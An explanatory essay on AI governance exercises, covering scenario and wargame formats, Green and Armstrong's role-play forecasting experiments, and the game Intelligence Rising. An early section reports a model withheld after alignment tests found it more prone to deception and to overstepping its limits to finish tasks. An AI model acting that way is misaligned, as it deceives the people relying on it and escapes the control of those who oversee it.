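# State, corporate and civil society actors in AI governance scenarios and simulations

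## What a multi-actor AI governance exercise is

A multi-actor exercise is a scenario, game or simulation in which several decision-makers affect one another. In AI governance these are usually governments, the companies that build the most capable models (frontier developers) and civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business such as advocacy groups, unions, charities, professional bodies and research communities. The news media sometimes have their own role. People run these exercises to work out what might happen, practise for it or teach others about it. The formats range from an afternoon's discussion to a mathematical model.

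### One decision and the actors around it

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its limits to finish a task. OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with dropping the release but does not think a private company should decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

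In such a case, the developer holds technical information. It has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them, and outsiders depend on what it chooses to show. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that earlier that month Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

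States have legal force, but they often make some progress just by asking. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Export controls are more coercive. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers lost access to Claude Mythos 5 for a time in 2026, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations after the government lifted controls on the model and gave its approval.

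Civil society can provide scrutiny and mobilise people, and some of its members have the public's trust, but it has no test results of its own and cannot forbid anything. A union can call a strike, and an advocacy group can organise a boycott or go to court. A small example of scrutiny is the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* of a model, which collects outside experts' comments for journalists.

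What each actor has is of little use without what the others have. A regulator that cannot see the tests does not know when to use its powers, and campaigners cannot campaign about something until somebody discloses it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists conditions from earlier literature under which acting out a problem is worthwhile. The outcome should depend on several parties' interacting decisions, the options should be ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Large changes and conflict between the parties strengthen the case.

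A release decision fits this description fairly well, including the unclear options, because a developer can do more than release a model or withhold it. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a restricted group but not to the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay might grow. Developers can also reverse a decision. Anthropic at first judged one model so disruptive that no existing safeguards would be enough, but it released a public version with safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

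### Five formats

The formats differ most in what turns a decision into an outcome.

A scenario is a described course of events that people use to think through decisions. It need not be a prediction. A ten-page scenario about the release decision might describe a company shipping the model, criminals using it to attack a hospital network, and a parliament reacting. The author decides everything that happens, including what each actor does.

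In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario in stages, and participants, usually in assigned roles, discuss how they would respond. For example, the participant playing the health minister has to say what she would do about the hospitals. *Utopia or Oblivion?* (Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, 2023) uses a strict definition, under which the exercise shows how people make decisions but does not portray the consequences.

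A wargame, which need not be about war, adds consequences, so the players' decisions change the situation that they and others face next. If the developer's team releases the model, the government's team begins its next turn in a world where the model is out. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials: people who make decisions, friction that makes deciding hard (an opponent, scarce money, missing information), and consequences to which the players must respond.

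In practice, these terms are used more loosely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) uses "tabletop exercise" for a turn-based game in which a facilitator resolves the teams' moves, which is a wargame under the NATO definition. It is safer to classify an exercise by what happens after a player decides than by its label.

In a mathematical model, which has no human players, the modeller writes down the actors, the options open to each and what each gains or loses from every combination of choices, then solves the equations or runs them forward on a computer. The developer releases its product whenever it gains more by releasing it than by holding it back, and the model is used to find how large a fine, or how alert a public, would change that decision. Anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the result, but no actor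 can do anything the modeller did not write in.

In a language-model simulation, a program gives a language model a description of each actor and asks it for that actor's next move. The program then feeds the moves back in as the situation for the next round. Fixed rules or another language model may determine the results. The moves depend on the model's training and on the wording of the instructions. NATO Allied Command Transformation would not call this a wargame, because it uses that word only for games in which humans make the decisions.

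These differences reflect an old trade-off between flexibility and repeatability. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) contrasts models, which cost a lot to set up but allow exact repeats and quick variations, with wargames, which are cheap to set up and flexible but hard to repeat. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) describes a similar choice between free-form games that nobody can replicate and rigid ones in which players normally cannot explore a branch the designer left out. Language-model simulations could avoid this trade-off, because a program can accept open-ended moves and still play the game a hundred times, but the moves may not resemble what people would do.

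### Where the methods come from

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for a *Kriegsspiel* (war game) and the chief of the general staff introduced it to the army. Later games included politics. *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959) describes yearly games in 1930s Germany that brought officers together with politicians, businessmen, the arms industry and the propaganda ministry. In one, the players had to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed games in which people played governments. Its staff first tried to give political and economic factors numerical values, but stopped because they thought this oversimplified the world. MIT (where Bloomfield worked), Columbia and West Point also took up the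 method.

Written scenarios have a separate history. Herman Kahn and others at RAND pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s, and Royal Dutch Shell popularized it in business after its planners used scenarios to weather the 1973 oil crisis better than competitors, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount. Exercises about AI began much more recently. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page in Oxford and Shahar Avin in Cambridge tested an unstructured role-play on AI strategy, which later grew into the game Intelligence Rising.

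### What the designer has to choose

Two exercises on the same subject can differ in which actors the participants play, which the facilitator plays, whether an actor has factions, what each player can do and know, who the players are, and how moves lead to results. Each of these choices limits what people can learn from the exercise.

Organisers usually choose which actors to include based on the problem the game examines. For a three-day game in 1958 about a coup in Poland, Bloomfield and his colleagues set up ten teams. The American, Soviet and East European teams were the strongest, but the organisers expected the crisis to reach the United Nations, so they added teams for groups of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some RAND games had only two or three teams, and the umpires decided the moves of everyone else. When umpires play an actor, its moves reflect what they expect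 it to do, and leaving an actor out of the game altogether assumes that it would do nothing.

*Corporations in the Crosshairs* (Lin-Greenberg, Harris and Cebul, 2026) describes a simulation in which 29 experts played out a renewed confrontation over Ukraine in 2030, with a commercial team alongside the Russian, European and American teams. Attacks on companies' assets could trigger escalation. Business leaders could give governments vital information and enlist other firms, but they might also put their own commercial interests first. Without a commercial team, the organisers would have had to introduce that tension themselves. A single simulation can show that these outcomes are possible, but it gives little evidence of how often they would happen.

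No exercise can include every stakeholder. Over about 30 events, Avin and colleagues tried out government and corporate roles, non-governmental ones (academics, advocacy groups, think tanks) and supranational ones such as the EU. They note that the list of stakeholders keeps growing and that power among them remains unequal. Unequal power is the usual reason for leaving civil society out, which is reasonable if the designer already knows how little influence civil society has, but not if the exercise is meant to find that out.

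A unitary actor is an organisation or country that the exercise treats as a single decision-maker with one set of goals. When students played, Bloomfield recommended splitting the American team into civilian and military leaders, Congress and public opinion, because students learn from seeing how a government works internally. For professionals, he thought the split was useful mainly as a check that no significant factor had been left out. In the release decision, treating the developer as unitary hides any disagreement between its safety and sales staff, and treating the government as unitary hides the conflict between the ministry that wants the product on the market and the agency that fears it. This treatment distorts civil society most, because a union, a children's charity and a network of researchers may want opposite things and have no common leader who can commit them to something,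 as a chief executive can commit a company.

The rules also set what each player may see and do. During the Second World War, a Royal Navy unit that developed tactics against submarines hid the submarines' tracks from the players and let those commanding escort ships view the game only through a restrictive screen. Designers of an AI exercise similarly decide whether the government's player sees the developer's test results, and how early. They need to set players' powers with the same care, because if the rules allow only research projects, regulations and treaties, someone playing a union can talk to the other teams but has no move to make.

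Players may not know how the actors they represent would behave. Bloomfield worried that "culture-bound Americans" would not react like the foreigners they were playing, and suggested that nationals of a country might play their own side. AI games have a similar problem with companies. Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but were much less familiar with the heads of technology companies and AI laboratories. Players may therefore be largely guessing when they decide what a company does.

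Finally, adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' actions. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, experts may rule on the outcome, the players may agree on it, a model may calculate it, or fixed rules may determine it. Many games also use dice. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player", and Bloomfield illustrates the risk with a 1958 game at MIT. Students in the game anticipated the coming revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, but the umpires doubted that the move was plausible. If they had struck it out, the game would have lost its best insight.

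### Four purposes

Organisers may use an exercise to teach, to rehearse a response, to explore what could happen or to forecast what will happen. They often have more than one of these purposes in mind, but each purpose needs its own kind of evidence.

Much of the evidence that games teach is testimony from players. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, surveyed 82 of the 148 people who had played in MIT's political games. Overall, they rated gaming highest for teaching and training, then for policy planning, then for research, and about 70% said they had learned something. These are players' opinions, gathered by the centre that ran the games. The survey's one firmer test asked for the most likely American policy, and its outcome, in 14 situations from the games. Those who had played the relevant game answered much like those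 who had not. Barringer and Whaley took this as a sign that games do not narrow a player's thinking, but it is equally consistent with the games not changing players' expectations, however much players felt they had learned.

A rehearsal succeeds if it exposes a fault in the participants' own arrangements, and they can check this without waiting for a crisis. In 1905 a British general, J. M. Grierson, ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, and the army reworked its plans. The method has civilian uses too. In the foreword to the Bundeswehr's wargaming handbook, General Carsten Breuer recalls that the German government's coronavirus crisis team, which he led, used the Prussian method of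 wargaming to think through the next wave of infections.

Exploration is a less demanding goal than forecasting. An exploratory exercise succeeds if it turns up an important possibility that the participants had missed, even if that possibility never comes about. The MIT players gave gaming 4.2 out of 6 for discovering unexpected policy options, and 3.4 for determining how other actors would probably react. Admiral Nimitz said after the war that the US Naval War College had played out the conflict with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. His remark is better evidence of coverage than of prediction, though people often cite it as the latter. Officers who have played through a great many possible wars will recognise much of the real one without having known which it would be.

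Forecasting is the purpose with the weakest support in this older literature. The British and NATO handbooks both state that wargames are not predictive, and the British one adds that a game can show that an event is plausible without showing that it is probable. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban give the example of US Defense Department games in which China reportedly succeeded in invading Taiwan. If the reports led to better defences and a real invasion then failed, the games would have been useful even though they were wrong as forecasts. Bloomfield listed some striking correct predictions, including a 1956 RAND game with a partial Soviet withdrawal from Germany and a split in NATO over using force against Nasser's Egypt, but he still thought prediction the most doubtful use of the method. A few correct predictions picked out afterwards prove little without the incorrect ones. A proper test would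 have people act out many conflicts with known outcomes and compare the results with the forecasts of people who only thought about those conflicts.

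## Does acting out the parties' roles improve forecasts?

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong ran tests of roughly this kind. They described real conflicts to people, most of them disguised, and compared several ways of forecasting the decision that ended each one. In a simulated interaction, people play the parties, and the outcome they reach is the forecast. Other participants used unaided judgement, choosing the decision they thought most likely after reading the description. Green also put the conflicts to experts in game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. If simulated interaction forecasts better than the other methods, that supports an assumption behind multi-actor exercises, that separate people playing separate parties will foresee things that one person imagining all of them would miss.

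### A nurses' strike, from role briefs to score

One conflict in Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) was a pay dispute at a hospital. Nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller rise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors, and a government agency had appointed a mediator. The principal negotiator thought Green's description of the dispute was fair and accurate.

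Each group had five players: two for management, two for the union and one mediator. They read their own role brief before the description of the dispute. This order can affect the outcome. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, cites an experiment in which 47 pairs who read their roles before a law case reached different outcomes from 47 pairs who read them afterwards.

The players then put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and agreed when and where to negotiate. They could improvise as long as they stayed in role and kept to the description. The mediators waited elsewhere. If the two sides had not settled within 30 minutes, they had to accept their mediator, a rule that imitated the effect of the employment law at the time. Most groups took between 45 minutes and an hour. At the end, each player wrote down which decision on a printed list matched the group's agreement. If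 time had run out, players wrote down the decision they thought the group would have reached.

Green counted a group as right if its decision matched the strike's real outcome, a rather vague compromise. Of the 22 groups, 18 (82%) were right, compared with the third expected from picking from the list at random. Among people who only read the material, 68% of the students and half of the game theorists chose the right answer, so this was one of the easier conflicts. If Green had run the role-plays before the strike ended, he could have read the result as an 82% chance of that compromise.

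Two of the 18 successes are weaker evidence than the rest. The groups were people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, and neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half. Green counted them as right because they chose the real decision when he asked how their talks would have ended. Their answers were judgements, which are slightly different from an outcome of the negotiation.

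### Results across the conflicts

The 2002 study covered six conflicts and used Armstrong's earlier role-play results for four of them. Role-plays with 933 people produced 158 forecasts, and 64% were correct, averaged across the conflicts. The 21 game theorists were right 37% of the time and the unaided judges 28%, compared with 27% for a random choice.

In one of the six conflicts, Panalba, players formed the board of a drug company and decided what to do about a drug that the US regulator wanted off the market, but nobody played the regulator or the patients. Game theorists did better than role-players here (84% against 76%). Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued for excluding Panalba because it involved no interaction between parties. Without it, role-play was right 61% of the time, and game theorists and unaided judges did about as well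 as chance. Excluding a case after seeing the results is usually suspect, and this was the game theorists' best case. However, Armstrong had already written in 2001 that role-play suits conflicts in which a few parties interact, and role-play was the most accurate method overall with or without Panalba.

For *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green left out Panalba and added three new conflicts. The table gives the combined results, including some later forecasts by unaided judges.

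| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to win state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners split revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker proposes to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telecoms company tries to take over a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
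| Steel company's managers decide on new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Simulated interaction was the most accurate method in every row, though some of its results rest on only a few groups. Its 40% in the takeover, for example, means four groups out of ten. Combining the groups' results improved accuracy a lot. The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three.

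Most people would not have expected this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction with novices and 30% for novices' own judgement. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts in conflicts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing.

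People may therefore distrust a role-play even when it is right. Executives of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once played the managers of the generating companies in a market that was about to change. They behaved so differently in the role-play from how they believed companies would behave that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future", but this is a single success recalled from memory.

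### Why interaction might help

In Armstrong's explanation, the two sides in a negotiation react to each other's moves until they decide something. A forecaster working alone has to guess every move, and each guess depends on the ones before it. In a role-play, the person playing the union does not have to predict management's offer, because the players of management make one. She only has to respond roughly as a real union negotiator would. Players' mistakes can add up too, so the explanation holds only if responding in role is easier than predicting someone else's response. That seems plausible to me for ordinary bargaining, but the experiments do not test it directly.

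Two experiments suggest that thinking about the parties' roles, without acting them out, does little to improve forecasts. Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss either the artists' or the supermarket conflict from the decision-makers' perspectives, then predict the outcome. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had no information about the roles. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes by asking 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they treated as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think through how each party would see the situation. Across nine conflicts, the experts' forecasts were right 31% of the time and the second-year students' 33%, compared with 28% for guessing and 60% for simulated interaction.

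This is the most direct evidence for giving each party its own player, but role-players differ from people doing role thinking in two ways. They interact with each other, and each defends one side instead of considering all of them. Green cites an experiment in which people who read identical material about a legal dispute gave different estimates of a fair judgement depending on whether they expected to represent the complainant or the defendant. Real parties have such biases and a neutral forecaster does not, so the players' partisanship may make a role-play more accurate.

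Role-players reached agreement less often than people giving opinions predicted in one conflict and more often in another, so acting out the roles does not simply make players more stubborn. Armstrong helped negotiate new royalties between a journal's editors and its publisher, and he confidently expected an agreement. The talks failed, as they did in 42% of the role-plays, while only 12% of the people giving opinions predicted failure. In the supermarket conflict, Philco, the appliance maker, proposed a discount on customers' monthly payments based on their grocery spending. The supermarket chain accepted, as did most role-players, but very few of the people giving opinions expected it to.

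The Panalba results suggest that discussion within a party matters as well. Of 71 people asked as individuals, 2% said they would keep marketing the drug and fight a ban. Of the 83 groups that played the board, 76% chose to do so, as did the real company. In another study that Armstrong describes, 39% of people who voted alone in the role of a board member wanted to withdraw the drug, but no board that met decided to. If AI companies are similar, an exercise that has one player represent a developer could make the developer look more cautious than its board would be.

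A single forecaster with a good method can still beat chance. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), experts who made disciplined use of analogies with past conflicts were right 45% of the time. Armstrong notes that this method needs many similar cases and works poorly for new situations and large changes, which limits its use for advanced AI.

### Objections and replies

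How far the results generalise depends on the number of conflicts, and the experiments covered only eight or nine, despite having many participants. If simulated interaction and game theorists were equally accurate, simulated interaction would have about a 1 in 256 chance of being more accurate in all eight comparisons. That result is impressive only if the conflicts are a fair sample. Green admits that he cannot show they are, and suggests that choosing conflicts with readily available information may have skewed the selection.

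Armstrong himself raised a related worry, that researchers may pick conflicts because the outcome surprised the experts. He replied that role-play reduced errors about as much in the easy cases as in the hard ones. I do not find this fully convincing, since all the cases could share the same bias.

A better check is to split the table by who prepared the material. In the three conflicts that Armstrong had used earlier (the artists, the football players and the supermarkets), unaided judges averaged 11% and role-players 55%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the judges' low score suggests that these cases were unusually surprising. In the five conflicts that Green prepared, the judges averaged 43% and the role-players 66%, against 30% for guessing. Role-play's advantage over unaided judgement was 44 percentage points in Armstrong's conflicts and 23 in Green's. The selection of cases probably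 inflates the overall result, but a substantial advantage remains.

The use of students is a less serious problem than it looks. Inexperienced players would normally make a role-play less realistic, but the students still did better than the game theorists. Armstrong also cites a review of political role-playing in which experts and novices produced similar results. But students can imagine a pay dispute fairly easily, so the experiments provide little evidence about roles that players barely understand.

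The short list of outcomes is more troubling. For all but two of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong compiled the list after the conflict was over, and the role-players knew they would have to match their decision to one of the options. Everyone used the same list, so the comparison between methods is fair, but 62% may be too optimistic for a conflict in which nobody has worked out the options. Green partly addressed this by asking five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

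Two commentaries on the 2002 paper, *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models* by Erev, Roth and colleagues (2002) and one by Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. In response, Green chose the three new conflicts to match types that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% to 39%, but simulated interaction reached 63% on the same three conflicts. Green concedes that he found no sign that any of the experts built a formal model, so the results don't show how well a carefully built mathematical model would do compared with the game theorists' guesses.

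The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Armstrong ran the early experiments and wrote a favourable commentary on Green's. With the editor's permission, he also told Green before the review was finished that the journal would accept the 2002 paper if Green answered the reviewers' substantive concerns reasonably. In 2005 Green could find no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green maintained that role-play should be preferred for forecasting decisions in conflicts, but wrote that a replication by advocates of game theory would be valuable. Such a replication would be more useful than another reanalysis of the same conflicts.

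### What carries over to AI governance

Avin and colleagues cite the role-thinking result in support of their AI role-play. Part of the argument applies well to AI, because decisions about AI often involve conflict between parties who react to each other, and the changes may be too large for experts to rely on experience. However, role-play's advantage may depend on having human players, since one joint prompt can beat separate language-model agents.

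The experiments offer much less support for two of the conditions that Avin and colleagues list: many organisations and poorly known options. Armstrong thinks the method works best with two parties, because a role-play with many viewpoints is hard to match to the real situation. His example is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where students representing states, interest groups and politicians try to predict a party's presidential candidate. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the convention and the polls were each right eight times.

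The tested conflicts also ended in decisions by the parties themselves, so they needed no adjudication. AI exercises usually need someone to rule on matters such as whether a safeguard fails, and Green's results are not evidence that such rulings are accurate. AI exercises also often cover several years. If an exercise had an independent 62% chance of forecasting each of three successive decisions correctly, it would get all three right about 24% of the time.

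A single role-play is weak evidence even for forecasting one decision, because individual role-plays were wrong nearly four times in ten. Armstrong recommends running about ten sessions, half of them with a separately written description of the situation, and more if the results differ greatly.

The artists' protest is the closest case to civil society facing a government. The government gave in to the artists' demands, which only 5% of unaided judges and 6% of game theorists expected. Role-players did better, at 29%, but this was their worst result. The case shows how an analyst working alone who writes the protesters' part could miss that they might win, but one conflict is not enough to conclude that forecasters generally underestimate protesters.

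The experiments would apply most directly to a narrow question, such as what conditions a developer and a regulator will agree on for releasing one model. A forecaster could list the possible agreements before the talks begin, run ten role-play sessions with different players, and compare the most common result with the agreement the two sides eventually sign.

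## Intelligence Rising, a game of states and companies in a race

Players of Intelligence Rising try to get through roughly a decade of AI development in an afternoon, whereas Green's role-players settled a single dispute in about an hour. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and a few large technology companies, and each wants to be the first to build extremely powerful AI without causing a disaster. It is the best-documented game about AI governance, because its designers have published an outline of the rules, an account of an early version and a study of 43 later games.

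The designers call the technology at the end of the race radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In the game it is either AGI, here meaning a system that pursues goals on its own, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together can do almost everything.

### One turn

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, lists four teams: the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (the Chinese company behind WeChat). Some games use Microsoft or Baidu instead. A team usually has two or three players. A game has four to six turns, each of which represents two years and takes about half an hour to play.

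Every team has a score for each of four powers: hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion and laws), cyber power (the ability to hack others and defend against hacking) and budget. Teams also have AI talent points, which represent researchers, data and computing power combined.

At the start of a turn, a team discusses its strategy in private and then negotiates with the others, where it may make promises, form an alliance or issue threats. It then chooses two actions. At least one must be public, and the other can be secret, known only to the facilitator. Actions are open-ended, so the US team could spend soft power on a new law while China spends cyber power on breaking into Alphabet's systems. Because each team has only two actions, a government that uses one on an election and the other on a trade dispute has none left for AI that turn.

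The team also has to assign all its talent to research. Technologies come in a fixed order, called the technology tree, and each one makes others available. For example, a team that develops the "General Language Model" gains a point of talent. It can then develop a product that adds a point of budget, or an "Automated Propaganda" capability that adds a point of soft power. In later versions, the tree has one branch for language and knowledge of the world and another for systems that learn by acting in increasingly complex environments. Radically transformative AI is at the fourth and last level. Some technologies also bring a "concern", a harm that reduces global stability unless somebody deals with it.

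All the teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves everything at once by rolling six-sided dice, counting each five or six as a success. An action that needs only one success has a one-in-three chance with one die and about a 70% chance with three. The facilitator then describes what happened in the world, adjusts the scores and tells teams privately about their secret actions. Every second turn, the facilitator also rolls for a US presidential election.

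A team wins if one of its powers stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. A final dice roll determines whether the technology is safe, and more safety research by the teams improves the odds. Everybody loses if the technology is unsafe or if global stability reaches zero.

### From free-form role-play to a rulebook

Intelligence Rising began with far fewer rules. From 2018 to the middle of 2019, players could take almost any role and do whatever they had the time and imagination for. Before some games, the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player working out the role. The facilitator decided the results of players' actions, sometimes using random numbers. Avin and colleagues describe the final state of one game, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. By 2035, unemployment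 was 17.1%, most people were content because of a universal basic income, and newspapers reported that somebody had developed AGI, though sources disagreed about whether it was safe.

This format let players explore many situations, but the results depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of the world, and the games varied so much that it was hard to see patterns across them. In late summer 2019, the designers spent five days in Oxford turning the role-play into a structured game with eight roles: a president and a defence chief for each country, and a chief executive and a head of the AI lab for each company. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the new rules made games more consistent, helped a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from facilitators. Avin and colleagues also wanted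 talent to be scarce, because competition for it would push players towards more creative solutions.

The pandemic forced another redesign, and the designers began testing an online version in April 2020. It had a simpler technology tree and introduced the victory conditions and concerns. CSER says these later changes were partly meant to make the exercises easier to evaluate. In-person games resumed in 2022, and the designers found that players in the same room were more creative and less likely to be answering their email. The rules still left many decisions to the facilitator, such as what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company.

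A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen the game since 2022, and in 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of possible rules for advanced AI. By March 2025 the company teams included OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. *Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, describes a new game about AI's effects on science, which Google DeepMind staff designed with the charity. In June 2026 the two organisations and a British government research agency presented it in SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026).

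### A game that ended in a nuclear strike

Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, facilitated an early online game for five players: two for the United States and one each for China, Alphabet and Tencent. He and three of the players later wrote down what they remembered.

China's player had played the game before. He expected his opponents, who came from the AI safety community, to want a cooperative ending, so he decided to appear cooperative while secretly building up cyber power. China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four.

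The US team spent six years of game time on a treaty, the Singapore Agreement, which they negotiated mostly in a voice channel called "Singapore". Under it, the United States would stop Alphabet from researching more advanced capabilities, China would do the same with Tencent, and all safety research would be public. However, the treaty had no arbiter, and the companies that the facilitator controlled had not signed it and continued their research. China's player also left out a promise not to hack while redrafting the text in a hurry, and the US team signed without noticing.

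China's lead in cyber power then grew so large that it was close to winning. The US team told Alphabet that it would ignore any work the company did on autonomous cyber weapons, which would breach the treaty. Alphabet's player went further and openly researched the technology that would make AGI possible, because he worried that a company outside the treaty would build transformative AI first and thought Alphabet had done the most safety research. The US team had already used both its actions. One of its players had about two minutes in which he might have tried to intervene anyway, but by his own account he spent them in frustration.

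China responded by attacking Alphabet's servers and its headquarters in California. This left Alphabet with a single point of talent, and its attempt to build AGI failed. A newly elected US president retaliated with strategic nuclear weapons. The Chinese-led coalition still won through its cyber power, spent years checking that its CAIS was safe, and deployed it successfully after a roll of a ten-sided die. China used the CAIS to establish communist rule over the world.

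This is partly a lesson about treaties. The agreement had no independent verification and left out important companies, weaknesses that a real one could share. But the war also depended on a misunderstanding. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret and did not understand how secret actions worked. Gruetzemacher thought secrecy would have been more realistic, and that dice should have decided whether it succeeded, but the move surprised him. If the player had understood the rule better, China might not have found out in time to attack.

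The players were not always sure what they were supposed to imitate. One player on the US team wrote that he had wavered between playing a plausible US administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated it. He also noticed that one team could win or everybody could lose, but the teams could not win together.

### What the facilitators remember from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play, to identify recurring patterns. The study excludes games with the policy tree. It first appeared in 2024, then in the journal *Futures* in 2025.

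The recollections come from the three lead facilitators, Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox. Alexander Saeri, an expert in eliciting judgements who had not facilitated the games, gave each facilitator the notes from the games he had run. The facilitators then separately wrote answers to three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring behaviour and changes in their own views. Afterwards, Saeri led a session in which they sorted the answers into groups. Saeri is also one of the study's four authors, so he was not independent of it.

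The teams tended to form blocs along national lines. The players representing the Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. US companies usually sided with their government too, but they often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did.

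Companies spent a fair amount of time persuading both governments that AI safety was important, but they put most of their own research into more advanced AI. They turned to safety only near the end, often while trying to get governments to pay for it. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to delay over safety concerns. No team took it, whereas OpenAI did drop GPT-6.1 Astra, a much less powerful model. Players apparently found it easier to agree to a pause before anybody had reached that level, and games in which they did so often ended better.

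Cooperation was difficult and usually came from governments, which would nationalise a company or draw several companies into a public-private partnership. Full nationalisation was more common in China. In the American partnerships, the companies often kept the final decision about deployment, while the state defended them with military force if necessary. Only a few games produced an international agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources defected.

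Governments mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Some players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating a large share of jobs or nearing radically transformative AI. Global stability started at 7 out of 10 and could fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes shifted their attention elsewhere in later turns.

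Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of secret research methods was one of the most common events. It often surprised the victims late in the game, when a rival had the technology they had spent years developing. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader. Computing power was another source of conflict, and in about a third of the most recent games it was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Losing that supply slowed the Western companies but did not stop them.

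The US government and US companies also bargained over autonomous weapons. The government wanted them, but the companies had more of the researchers needed to build them. Companies sometimes refused, but in quite a few games they agreed in exchange for government resources, and they often did the research in secret.

### How much the rules and the players explain

The study relies mainly on facilitators' memories. Facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote a client report for about a quarter of the games. The findings are described with phrases such as "in most games" and "in quite a few games", so it is hard to tell whether a pattern appeared in 15 games or in 35. The forms recorded how strongly each of eleven themes had featured, including espionage and international agreements, so rough figures for those 17 games would have been useful. Having independent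 researchers code transcripts would be better still, because a facilitator probably remembers an in-game nuclear war more clearly than an uneventful negotiation.

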